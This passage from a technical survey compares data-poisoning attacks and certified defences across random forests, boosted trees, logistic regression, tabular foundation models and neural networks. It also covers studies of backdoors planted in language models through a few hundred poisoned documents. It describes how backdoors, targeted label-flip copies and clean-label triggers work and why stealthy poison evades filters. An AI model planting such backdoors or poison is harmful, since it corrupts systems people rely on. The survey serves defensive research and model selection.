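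In bagging, each model trains on an independent random sample, so one poisoned row can reach several models. Bagging's certificates usually hold only with high probability. Levine and Feizi report that, for the typical test image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these certificates were smaller than those from their own method.

### Adding noise to the labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives a certificate for linear models without splitting the data. Conceptually, the owner flips each training label with probability q, trains a model, and repeats this many times with fresh random flips. The final prediction is the label that most of these models predict. A few flips by an attacker hardly change the distribution of noisy training sets, so they cannot overturn a clear majority.

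For two classes, let p be the share of models that choose the winning label. The prediction cannot change if the attacker flips at most

r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))]

labels, rounded down. With q = 0.4 and a 99% majority, r is 19. With a 90% majority it is only 6. Less noise gives a smaller certificate for the same majority, and at q = 0.1 even 99% of the votes cannot guarantee safety against one flip. But more noise also gives the models worse labels to learn from, which can make the majority smaller and the predictions less accurate.

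Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the repeated training by using linear least squares. Such a model's score for any input is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate a lower limit on p directly. The attacker must not have influenced the model's features. To distinguish the digits 1 and 7, they used 50 features from a small convolutional network trained on the other eight digits. The certificate covers only the linear model on top, because the network was fixed before any suspect labels were used.

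Clean accuracy on the two digits was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended classifier, a difference of about 100 of the 2,163 test images. The undefended classifier was in effect a logistic regression on features from a network, so some of the gap may come from the switch to least squares rather than from the noise. On the film reviews, noise alone barely changed accuracy, which was 79.1% at q = 0.01 and 79.0% at q = 0.1.

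The defence gave substantial protection on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images. Without it, an attacker could change the prediction for more than 99% of the test images with at most 23 label flips, choosing different flips for each image. With it, the model was provably correct on 81.3% of the test images against any 23 flips, or 1.3% of the labels. The method did less well with the ten classes of the full MNIST dataset, where Levine and Feizi note that its clean accuracy was below 60%, compared with more than 93% for their label-flipping version of subset voting.

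### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy also relies on randomness, but it limits the influence of whole rows and not only of their labels. Researchers developed it to keep a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one row and any set S of possible outcomes,

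P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(B) ∈ S).

Here ε measures the strength of the privacy guarantee, not the amount of poison. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The set S could contain every model that lets a particular spam email through.

An attacker who changes k rows can be treated as making k single changes in succession. Each one multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most

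e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε).

Suppose ε is 0.1 and training on clean data produces a model that lets the spam email through 1% of the time. Changing ten rows can raise this to at most 2.7%. Changing fifty could multiply it by up to 148, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The same factors apply to the average error rate, so an average error of 5% on clean data could rise to as much as 13.6% after ten changes. The guarantee depends on the number of changed rows, not their share of the data, so the bound for ten changed rows is the same in a dataset of a thousand rows as in one of a million. Many practical procedures satisfy a weaker definition that allows a small extra probability of failure, which also accumulates as more rows are changed.

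The randomness lowers clean accuracy. The simplest private method for two classes is to train an ordinary classifier and output its label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and the opposite label otherwise. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the expected accuracy falls to 90.7% for ε = 3, 70.8% for ε = 1 and 52.2% for ε = 0.1. The setting that gave useful protection against ten rows in the spam example was ε = 0.1, where the output is little better than random guessing.

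This simple method loses more accuracy than better ones because it adds enough noise to hide a change in any prediction, even though a single row rarely affects most of them. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) describe such noise as often excessive and propose adding less where they can prove that a prediction is stable. Adding noise during training usually gives a better balance between privacy and accuracy than adding it to the predictions, though it can still affect some groups more than others. A large training set generally reduces the loss of accuracy, because each row has less influence and takes less noise to hide.

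### Following every possible training run of a small network

Antidote's approach of analysing training as it stands also has a counterpart for neural networks. In ordinary training, the weights move a little after each batch of examples. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, follow every value that poisoning could give each weight:

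1. Before training, each weight has one known starting value.
2. For each batch, the method calculates the range of changes that every example could cause, including the changes if an attacker had tampered with it.
3. For each weight, it assumes that the attacker chose the n examples that could move that weight furthest, and widens the weight's range accordingly.
4. After training, it checks whether an input would receive the same label for every combination of weights within the ranges.

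If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the owner also has to cap each example's influence on the weights. Suppose the cap is 1 in either direction, the batch has 1,000 examples and the attacker may replace 10. The attacker can then change the average push on a weight by at most 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attack can shift the weight by up to 0.002 either way in one step. The range of possible values for each weight also widens in later steps, because the push from a clean example depends on the current weights, which are now uncertain.

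This makes long training and deep networks hard to certify. The method also assumes that the attacker can do the most harm possible to every weight at once, although the examples that most harm one weight are rarely the worst for another. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Training this way may reduce clean accuracy.

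They tested networks of several kinds:

- **Household electricity use.** A network with one hidden layer of 50 units learned to predict a number from 11 features. The training set had about two million rows, in batches of 10,000. The method could still limit the prediction error usefully when an attacker might have slightly altered every row.
- **Handwritten digits.** The researchers reduced each MNIST image to 32 numbers and treated all 60,000 training images as one batch, which they used three times. They considered only label flips. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a correct label is guaranteed, exceeded that of Rosenfeld and colleagues' method when there were few flips. It never exceeded that of subset voting with 3,000 models.
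- **Eye scans.** A network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units learned to separate healthy eyes from diseased ones. The researchers first trained it without the rarest disease, then trained only its final part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease and might be poisoned.

When about 600 labels per batch (10%) could be wrong, the guaranteed accuracy on the eye scans fell to the model's accuracy before the additional training. At higher rates, the owner could not rule out that training on the new scans had made the classifier worse. Guarantees against backdoors were much weaker. Even without poisoned training data, a change of 0.009 per pixel at test time reduced the guaranteed accuracy on altered scans to below 50%.

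The limit of n poisoned examples applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. A limit of 100 in every batch of 10,000 corresponds to a poisoning rate of 1%, but the guarantee fails if 200 poisoned examples end up in the same batch. An owner relying on such a certificate has to consider how the data is divided into batches as well as how many poisoned examples an attacker could supply.

The calculation takes little compute compared with training thousands of models. In most experiments it added less than about 130% to the time for each training step, but for the eye scans it raised the time per step from 0.10 to 0.96 seconds.

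### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper by Sosnin and colleagues reduces the imprecision by treating all of training as one optimisation problem. They tested this on a support vector machine with 10 weights and 128 training points, one of which might have a flipped label. The original method gave the weights ranges with a total width of 339.7 and took 2.2 seconds. The exact method reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. For each weight, at least one of the 128 possible flips produced the value at the end of its range, so none of the ranges could be narrower.

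There were so few possible attacks that the researchers could check the answer by retraining the model once for each flip. The exact method would be more useful where there are too many attacks to try, but its optimisation problem grows with network size, batch size and the number of training steps. For MNIST and the eye scans, the 2025 paper still uses the faster but less precise ranges, and subset voting gave stronger guarantees in every comparison on MNIST. Later work on certificates includes a paper on backdoors, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

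## Simple models and larger networks attacked side by side

Certificates rest on different assumptions for each kind of model, so we cannot use them to tell which kind poisoning harms most. A fairer test is to train several models on the same poisoned data. Few researchers have done this with both simple classifiers and larger networks, and those who have mostly studied backdoors and attacks that cause a single wrong prediction, rather than drops in overall accuracy.

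### One mislabelled copy of the target

The broadest comparison includes two tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. To label a row from an unfamiliar table, such a model reads the row along with a set of labelled rows, called the context, and makes a prediction without further training. The context serves the same purpose as an ordinary classifier's training set, so an attacker can poison it in the same way.

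*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) attacked two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, along with a random forest, CatBoost and logistic regression. The attacker wants the model to mislabel one row, the target, and knows its features in advance, as someone submitting their own loan application would. The attacker replaces one or more random rows of the data with exact copies of the target that carry the wrong label.

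The 30 datasets all had two classes and only numerical features. Each model trained on or read at most 2,400 rows, so one copy was a poisoning rate of about 0.04% in the largest datasets. Alparslan attacked 1,480 targets one at a time and retrained the three ordinary models for every attack. The table gives the attack success rate for each model, averaged over the datasets and counting only targets that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

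| Model | AUC without attack | Targets correct without attack | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.922 | 1,235 | 98.7% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 0.930 | 1,252 | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 0.885 | 1,159 | 1.8% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| TabICL | 0.958 | 1,307 | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 0.962 | 1,316 | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

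AUC measures how well a model ranks examples, as the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Logistic regression misranked 11.5% of pairs with one example from each class, about three times as many as TabPFN.

Alparslan also repeated every attack with copies that carried the correct label. Across all the models and datasets, and with up to five copies, this changed only one correct prediction to a wrong one, so the damage came from the false label and not from the duplication. For the two foundation models, average AUC on the other test rows moved by at most 0.001, so an owner who monitored overall performance would not have noticed the attack.

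### Why one copy defeats the forest

A short calculation, which does not come from Alparslan's paper, accounts for the forest's result. The forest used the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used software library. It had 100 trees, and each learned from a resample made by drawing n times, with replacement, from the n training rows. A given row is missing from a resample with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%,

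so about 63% of the trees see the mislabelled copy. Each tree grew until every leaf contained only one label. The target has the same features as the copy, so it passes every test with the same result and reaches the same leaf, where the only label is the wrong one. About 63 of the 100 trees therefore vote for the wrong label, even if the other 37 all vote correctly. The number varies from forest to forest with a standard deviation of about 4.8, and the chance that at most 50 trees contain the copy is about 0.4%.

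The exceptions fit the calculation too. One copy failed to change the forest's prediction for 16 targets, and all 16 had a genuine duplicate in the training data with the correct label. With one such duplicate, about 13.5% of the trees contain neither it nor the copy, and most of these vote correctly. The other trees split evenly between the two labels on average, because each tree either contains just one of the two rows or puts both in a leaf that no test can divide. The wrong label therefore gets about 43% of the vote, which is too little to change the prediction.

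The 63% hardly depends on n, the number of training rows. A forest with these settings trained on ten million rows would be about as vulnerable to an exact copy of the target input as one trained on 2,400, although the poisoning rate would be thousands of times lower. Random flips harm a forest far less because they seldom coincide with that input.

This weakness comes from the settings as much as from the forest itself. If every leaf had to hold at least ten training examples, one copy would usually share its leaf with about nine genuine neighbours. Where those neighbours have the correct label, the attacker would need roughly five copies to change the leaf's prediction. Larger leaves might also lower clean accuracy. Alparslan tested only the default settings, but noted that more strongly regularised models might be harder to attack.

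### Why logistic regression resists, and what that is worth

A linear model cannot fit one point's label separately from the rest, because all the rows share the same weights and a single row has little effect on them. In least-squares regression, a close relative of logistic regression, a row's own label contributes on average p/n of its prediction, where p is the number of weights and n the number of rows. With 10 features, an intercept and 2,400 rows, that is 11/2,400, or about 0.5%. Alparslan found a similarly small effect. One copy typically changed the predicted probability of the wrong label by 0.003, which is enough to flip a prediction only if it was already almost evenly balanced.

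The ratio p/n also suggests that the protection should weaken when a dataset has few rows per feature. The four datasets with the fewest had between 10 and 28. On those four, five copies flipped between 24% and 35% of the logistic regression's predictions, compared with an average of 9% over all 30 datasets. The highest figure, 56%, came from credit card fraud, where the training data held only four genuine examples of fraud, so five copies labelled as fraud more than doubled that class.

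This kind of resistance can be worth very little, since a classifier that gave every row the same label would resist the attack completely. Logistic regression mislabelled 321 of the 1,480 targets without any attack, compared with 164 for TabPFN, and many of those extra errors probably come from the same rigidity that protects it. On recordings of brain activity, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.659, while both foundation models scored above 0.99.

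But on six of the 30 datasets, logistic regression's AUC was no more than 0.01 below TabPFN's, and one copy flipped at most 5% of its predictions. On measurements of genuine and forged banknotes, its AUC rounded to 1.000 and even five copies flipped none of its predictions, whereas one copy flipped 94% of the forest's. An owner with data like this loses almost no AUC by choosing the linear model.

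### CatBoost and the foundation models

CatBoost falls between the forest and logistic regression, and its settings may explain why. It built 1,000 trees of depth six, each with at most 64 leaves. With 2,400 rows, the average leaf holds at least 37, so a copy has little effect on any single tree. But later trees keep correcting the model's error on the copy until the model fits it, so the copy's effect can build up over many trees.

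The foundation models are not trained on the table, yet one copy flipped about as many predictions in TabICL as in CatBoost. TabPFN's last step is a weighted vote of the context rows, so Alparslan could see which rows supported the wrong label. For predictions that one copy flipped, the copy received 31% of the weight on average. Genuine rows of the wrong class received another 45%, up from 11% without the attack, so the copy supplied only part of the wrong label's support. With three copies, the copies together received 72% of the weight.

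TabICL classifies the target from a list of numbers that represents it, and the copy shifted this representation towards the wrong class. Among the 25 genuine rows whose representations were nearest the target's, about one had the wrong label without an attack, compared with about 21 when a single copy flipped the prediction. These measurements describe what happened inside the two models but do not establish why, because Alparslan did not intervene in their calculations.

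These models have similar overall averages, but the averages would be a poor guide to which model is safer on a new table. TabICL and TabPFN were vulnerable on much the same datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. CatBoost's rank correlation with them was only 0.10 and 0.21. One copy flipped 73% of CatBoost's predictions about diseased trees in satellite images, but none of TabICL's and 2% of TabPFN's. On electricity prices, one copy flipped 10% of CatBoost's predictions, compared with 50% and 87% for the foundation models.

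The choice of datasets may also have affected the comparison. Alparslan kept only datasets on which both foundation models had an AUC of at least 0.8, but did not require this of the other three models. An exact copy is also the easiest poison to find. Comparing every new row with the stored rows caught all the copies and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary test rows on average. This check does not depend on the model, so it would work just as well for a forest, but it would miss a poisoned row that only resembled the target.

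The models also differ in when an attack takes effect. Poisoned data affects a forest only once the owner retrains it. A foundation model may read its context from a database that people are still writing to. A false row then affects the next prediction, and the attacker can delete the row afterwards. To investigate a suspicious decision, the owner would need a record of the rows the model read.

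### Backdoors in XGBoost and in neural networks for tables

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) reports different results for backdoors. It compares boosted trees (XGBoost) with three neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer). The attacker added a trigger to between 1% and 10% of the training rows and gave those rows the target label. The attacker knew the model when attacking the networks, but reused a trigger designed for TabNet against XGBoost, which should have made that attack harder.

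The table covers Adult (census data on income) and Bank Marketing (responses to a bank's sales campaign), the two datasets on which the models differed most. The figures at each poisoning rate are averages over the attacker's two possible target labels.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 10% poison | Attack success, 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
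| Adult | XGBoost | 85.2% | 85.4% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Adult | TabNet | 85.5% | 84.5% | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Adult | SAINT | 86.4% | 85.7% | 92% | 96% | 89% | 98% |
| Adult | FT-Transformer | 86.4% | 86.0% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Bank Marketing | XGBoost | 85.3% | 84.6% | 94% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Bank Marketing | TabNet | 81.8% | 81.6% | 88% | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| Bank Marketing | SAINT | 85.4% | 85.2% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
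| Bank Marketing | FT-Transformer | 87.0% | 85.9% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

SAINT's 96% on Bank Marketing is for only one target label. For the other, the paper gives 10.00% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 100.0% at every higher rate up to 5%, so the 10.00% is probably a misprint for 100.0%.

XGBoost was no safer than the networks, even with a trigger designed for another model. On the other three datasets (forest cover, credit card fraud and simulated particle collisions), the attack success rate at the lowest poisoning rate was above 99% for every model except SAINT on the particle data, which had a rate of 95%. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within about one percentage point of its original level, and neither kind of model had a clear advantage.

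Small differences in the table deserve little weight. For one target label on Adult, the attack on SAINT succeeded 93% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2%, 79% at 5%, and about 95% at 10%. More poison should not weaken the backdoor, so training probably varied from run to run. FT-Transformer's clean accuracy on the particle data was 79.4% without poison and about 84% with it. Poison is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so a difference in training is a more likely explanation.

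Tajalli and colleagues also tried two older backdoor attacks, Tabdoor and an adaptation of BadNets. These did not always work, so their results show more clearly how the models differ. The table shows attack success rates for one target label at a poisoning rate of 2%.

| Data | Backdoor | XGBoost | TabNet | SAINT | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | BadNets | 100% | 53% | 88% | 87% |
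| Adult | Tabdoor | 19% | 2% | 17% | 15% |
| Adult | CatBack | 100% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Bank Marketing | BadNets | 100% | 73% | 96% | 96% |
| Bank Marketing | Tabdoor | 99% | 24% | 78% | 29% |
| Bank Marketing | CatBack | 97% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

Both older backdoors succeeded most often against XGBoost and least often against TabNet on both datasets. The newer attack removed most of that gap. A likely reason for XGBoost's weakness is that a tree can separate the rows with a trigger from the rest in one or two tests, which also made Khan and Abusaqer's random forest so easy to backdoor. A network has to reach the same result through gradual changes to its weights, and its vulnerability may depend more on the particular trigger.

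### Gradient boosting and a neural network for malware

The attackers in those experiments could assign any label to the poisoned rows, but someone who submits programs to a malware database usually cannot choose their labels. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied clean-label backdoors in this setting, planting the trigger in harmless programs.

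One study compared LightGBM, with 100 trees of up to 31 leaves, with a neural network of four fully connected layers. Both were trained on 600,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, each described by 2,351 features. Before the attack, the network had a slightly higher F1 score, 0.991 compared with 0.986 for LightGBM.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 6,000 programs, a trigger of 8 features let through more than 97% of the malicious programs that LightGBM had previously recognised. Even at 0.25%, the strongest attack let through more than half. Severi and colleagues found the network "generally more resilient", and the size of the trigger mattered more for it than the amount of poison. At a rate of 1%, attacks on the network succeeded about 95% of the time with a trigger of 32 features and 99% with 128. The attacker therefore had to change more of each program to get past the network than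 to get past LightGBM. Clean accuracy stayed close to its original level in both models.

This attacker could set any feature to any value that occurs in harmless programs. But Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that they could reliably alter while keeping a real program working. The table gives the attack success rates when the trigger used only these features, again with 1% poison.

| Trigger | LightGBM | Neural network |
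|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous version | 41% | 59% |
| Version that resembles harmless programs | 17% | 15% |
| Trigger designed on a different model | 45% | 43% |

The network's advantage disappears in the more realistic test. It did clearly worse than LightGBM in one case, and the gap in the other two was only about two points. The network is therefore more resilient against an attacker with unrealistic freedom, but the more realistic test gives little reason to choose either model for its resistance to poisoning.

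Filtering the data before training also helped the two models about equally. An algorithm that looks for unusual examples removed all 6,000 poisoned programs for the conspicuous version and for another like it, and each model then recognised at least 99% of the malicious programs with the trigger. It also deleted between 11,184 and 15,362 harmless programs, about 4–5% of the genuine ones in that class. Two other filters deleted between 45,000 and 137,597 harmless programs, nearly half of the class at worst, and still left many of the poisoned ones. None of the three filters worked reliably against the version that resembles harmless programs.

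Severi and colleagues also attacked a random forest and a linear support vector machine, using different data. With 1.5% poison, about 79% of malicious PDF files evaded the forest. With 2%, about 57% of malicious Android apps evaded the linear model. The forest's dataset had 10,000 files with 135 features each, while the linear model's had about 129,000 apps with more than 545,000 features, so the difference in evasion rates is weak evidence about how the two kinds of model compare.

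### An XGBoost model that never saw the poison

The results in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) look like strong evidence that XGBoost is safer than foundation models. The paper tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two collections of network traffic. Each run used 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows, and the figures are averages of five runs.

With a backdoor in 10 of the 2,000 rows, 96% of malicious traffic with the trigger got past TabPFN and 99.7% got past TabICL on the first collection. Both figures were above 99% on the second. The attack success rate against XGBoost was zero, however many rows the attacker altered. Relabelling malicious rows as harmless also left XGBoost's accuracy unchanged at 99.8%. At the highest relabelling rate, 20%, TabPFN's accuracy fell only to 98.9% on the first collection, but TabICL's fell to 88.2%, with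 a standard deviation of 7.3 points between runs.

XGBoost did so well because it learned from a clean version of the rows. Nassiri and colleagues state this and describe it as a negative control, a case in which the attack should have no effect. The result confirms that the attack on the foundation models worked through their context. It doesn't show which model is more robust, because only the foundation models received poisoned rows. When Tajalli and colleagues trained XGBoost on rows with a trigger, the backdoor nearly always worked.

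XGBoost received manipulated data in only one of the poisoning tests. In that test, the attacker could not change or relabel any rows, but could influence which genuine rows the model received, favouring those close to the other class. With 20% of the rows chosen this way, accuracy on the first collection fell from 99.56% to 99.54% for XGBoost, from 99.76% to 99.60% for TabPFN and from 99.78% to 99.70% for TabICL. These drops are all smaller than the variation between runs, so although the test treats the models alike, it cannot be used to rank them by robustness.

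The contrast between label flips and backdoors in the two foundation models is valid because both attacks acted on the same context. Ten rows sharing a trigger gave the attacker nearly complete control over inputs containing it, while label flips at the highest rate lowered TabPFN's accuracy by about a point.

### The effect of model size

A forest and a neural network differ in far more than the number of adjustable weights. To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to train the same kind of model in several sizes on the same poisoned data. The best such experiments use language models, networks trained to continue a text.

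In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) further trained 24 language models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples each, of which up to 2% were poisoned. They scored how much unwanted behaviour each model learned, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models learned more of it in the tests of compliance with harmful requests and political bias. In the harmful-request test, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher, assuming the paper uses the natural logarithm. Larger models also scored higher in the third test, a backdoor that made models write insecure code, but that trend could have been due to chance.

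The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may be unusually easy to poison, or that its training played a part. They also describe an earlier experiment with mixed results. After poisoning, a model with 770 million weights misclassified 40% of negative texts as positive, while versions with 3 and 11 billion weights misclassified nearly all. When the attacker tried to lower performance in general, the largest model was the least affected.

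Bowen and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed. In practice, developers train larger language models on more data, which might dilute the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

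Since model size and the amount of data grew together, larger models could have offset the dilution by learning better from a few examples. In other experiments in the same paper, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data while keeping the model the same. They trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and mixed different amounts of clean data into the further training of a model with 8 billion weights. The number of poisoned examples still mattered much more than their share of the data. If dilution has so little effect, then model size probably has little effect on this kind of backdoor either, which fits the weak trend that Bowen and colleagues found in their backdoor test.

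For small classifiers, these results mainly suggest that a backdoor that needs 5% of a laboratory dataset may not need 5% of a larger one. Alparslan's results suggest that this depends on the model. A copy of the target reaches 63% of a forest's trees however many rows there are, so only the number of copies matters for that attack. In logistic regression, each row has less influence as the training set grows, so the attacker needs more copies for the same effect. Experimenters should report the number of poisoned examples as well as the rate, because a rate of 1% could mean up to 110,000 poisoned rows on the 11-million-row particle data of Tajalli and colleagues but only about 110 on Bank Marketing.

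The language model results cannot show that a small classifier is safer than a large one. The smallest model in either set of size comparisons has 600 million weights, thousands of times more than a typical digit classifier, and a trend among very large models may not continue down to small ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that harmful training may remove the safety training of larger models more easily. This could explain part of the trend, but it would not apply to small classifiers such as spam filters, which have no safety training. Bowen and colleagues also left out label flipping, because it applies mainly to classifiers.

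### Results by type of attack

The ranking of the models varies across these experiments. The table lists the order for each type of attack, including the attacks on overall accuracy from the earlier experiments without a defence.

| Attack | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Random forests, linear models, small networks | The order depends on data and settings: a forest did best on images and worst of ten models on malware families |
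| Crafted images that lower overall accuracy | Logistic regression, two small networks | Logistic regression lost most; the order of the networks changed when the attack improved |
| One mislabelled copy of the target | Random forest, CatBoost, logistic regression, two foundation models | The forest nearly always failed, CatBoost and the foundation models about half of the time, and logistic regression rarely |
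| Backdoor with chosen labels | XGBoost, three networks for tables | All were highly vulnerable; older backdoors worked best on XGBoost |
| Clean-label backdoor in malware data | LightGBM, one network | LightGBM was more vulnerable if the attacker could change any feature; the two were about equal under realistic limits |

Logistic regression has the worst result in one row of the table and the best in another. Because it uses the same weights for every prediction, a few extreme training examples can shift the whole boundary, but a single ordinary-looking example can't change predictions only in a small region around it. A random forest with fully grown trees is less sensitive to extreme examples, but one ordinary-looking example can change its predictions nearby.

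The choice of model should therefore depend on what an attacker could do. A lender whose applicants can get false records into the training data has good reason to avoid a forest with single-example leaves, and a linear model is attractive if it is accurate enough. Replacing a network with boosted trees gave no detectable protection against backdoors in these experiments, so an owner mainly worried about backdoors would do better to control who can add data.

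## Why stealthy poisoning is harder to detect than crude poisoning

An owner who suspects poisoning can check the classifier's accuracy, the training examples, and the way the trained model reacts to its inputs. Crude poisoning shows up in the accuracy or the training examples. A stealthy attack barely changes accuracy and uses examples that look ordinary, so the owner must either search the model itself or use filters so strict that they discard much of the genuine data.

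### Losses too small to measure

Suppose a classifier normally labels 90% of images correctly, and its owner tests it on 2,000 of them. Chance in the choice of test images gives the measured accuracy a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7 percentage points. A loss of 7 points, which is what random label flips cost logistic regression at the highest rate in Khan and Abusaqer's MNIST experiment, means 140 extra mistakes and is about ten times the standard error. A loss of a tenth of a point means two extra mistakes, which nobody could tell from bad luck. The owner would need about 360,000 test images to make a tenth of a point twice the standard error.

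Testing an older, trusted model on the same 2,000 images reduces the error, but not enough. If exactly one of the two models is right on 40 of the images, chance typically moves the difference between their scores by about six images. The comparison also requires the owner to have an older model that no attacker has touched.

More test data would not reveal a targeted attack. If poisoning changes the decision on one loan application, accuracy on all the others can stay the same. Clean accuracy also doesn't reveal a backdoor, because the test set doesn't contain the trigger. Two models with the same clean accuracy could have attack success rates of 0% and 98%.

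### How much genuine data a filter has to discard

A filter examines the training data instead. It gives each example a suspicion score, such as its distance from the average of its class, and discards the examples with the highest scores. Suppose the scores of genuine examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while those of poisoned examples have mean d and the same standard deviation. To catch 95% of the poison, the filter has to discard everything above d − 1.645. The share of genuine examples it discards is then

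1 − Φ(d − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The table applies this to 10,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned. The last column gives the share of poisoned examples that the filter catches if the owner accepts losing only 1% of the genuine ones.

| Distance between means (d) | Genuine examples discarded to catch 95% of the poison | Number discarded, of 9,900 | Poison caught if only 1% of genuine examples may go |
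|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 92 | 95% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 868 | 75% |
| 2 | 36% | 3,576 | 37% |
| 1 | 74% | 7,331 | 9% |
| 0 | 95% | 9,405 | 1% |

Against crude poison, with the means for genuine and poisoned examples 4 standard deviations apart, the filter removes 95 poisoned examples and 92 genuine ones. Against stealthier poison, with the means 1 standard deviation apart, it removes three quarters of the dataset. The poisoning rate still falls only from 1% to about 0.2%, because the filter also removes so many genuine examples.

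A filter strict enough to catch stealthy poison also discards genuine examples, which can lower accuracy even when nobody has attacked. The size of the loss depends on the data. A classifier trained on a random quarter of a large dataset might do nearly as well as one trained on all of it, but a filter removes the most unusual genuine examples first, which may reduce accuracy more than random removal would. An owner who won't accept this loss can set a more lenient threshold, but the filter will then undo less of the damage if an attack comes.

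Poison is also harder to detect in real data than in a model with two normal curves. The owner doesn't know d, so can't calculate the right threshold, and usually has to estimate a typical score from data that may contain poison. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in 2018 that common filters for poisoned data can fail.

Poisoned examples that are hard to detect individually can be easier to detect as a group. With d = 1, a poisoned example is hard to tell from a genuine one. But if the scores are independent, the average score of 16 poisoned examples has a standard deviation of 1/4, which puts it 4 standard deviations above the average for genuine groups of that size. For a group of k examples, the distance grows from d to d√k. This is one reason to cluster the data before judging it, as Severi and colleagues did with network traffic. Clustering only works if the poisoned examples are similar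 enough to end up in the same group, so it doesn't help detect a single mislabelled row.

### Poison that matches a natural pattern

A better score would increase d, but in some cases no score can separate the poison from the rest. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without further assumptions, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural pattern in the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection. Every training image was still plausible and correctly labelled, but classifiers trained on these photographs became more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat.

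Some backdoors arise without an attacker. A classifier trained on the ordinary ImageNet data tends to predict "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of another object. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

The same argument applies to a spam filter. Suppose 50 legitimate emails in the training set end with a hospital's standard footer, and no spam does. The filter learns that the footer indicates legitimate mail, so a spammer who copies it gets through. The hospital may have sent those 50 emails, or an attacker may have planted them. If the training set is the same either way, a program that examines only the training set must give the same answer about whether the emails were planted, and that answer will be wrong in one of the two cases. The filter's owner needs other information,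 such as a record of who sent each email.

Every defence therefore relies on some assumption about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume and describe how each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can make them overlap |
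| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | A trigger such as a hat is neither, but looks natural |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Clean-label poison can help, because its labels are correct |
| Every pattern the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker controls | Many useful patterns are rare |

The last assumption is the one behind subset voting, and its failure is why large certificates lower clean accuracy.

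Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with some feature when k other training examples have it too. The strength of the feature is the increase from one more example,

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A backdoor has to raise g from a low value to a high one with few examples, so g must rise steeply somewhere. If a natural feature were stronger than the attacker's backdoor, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

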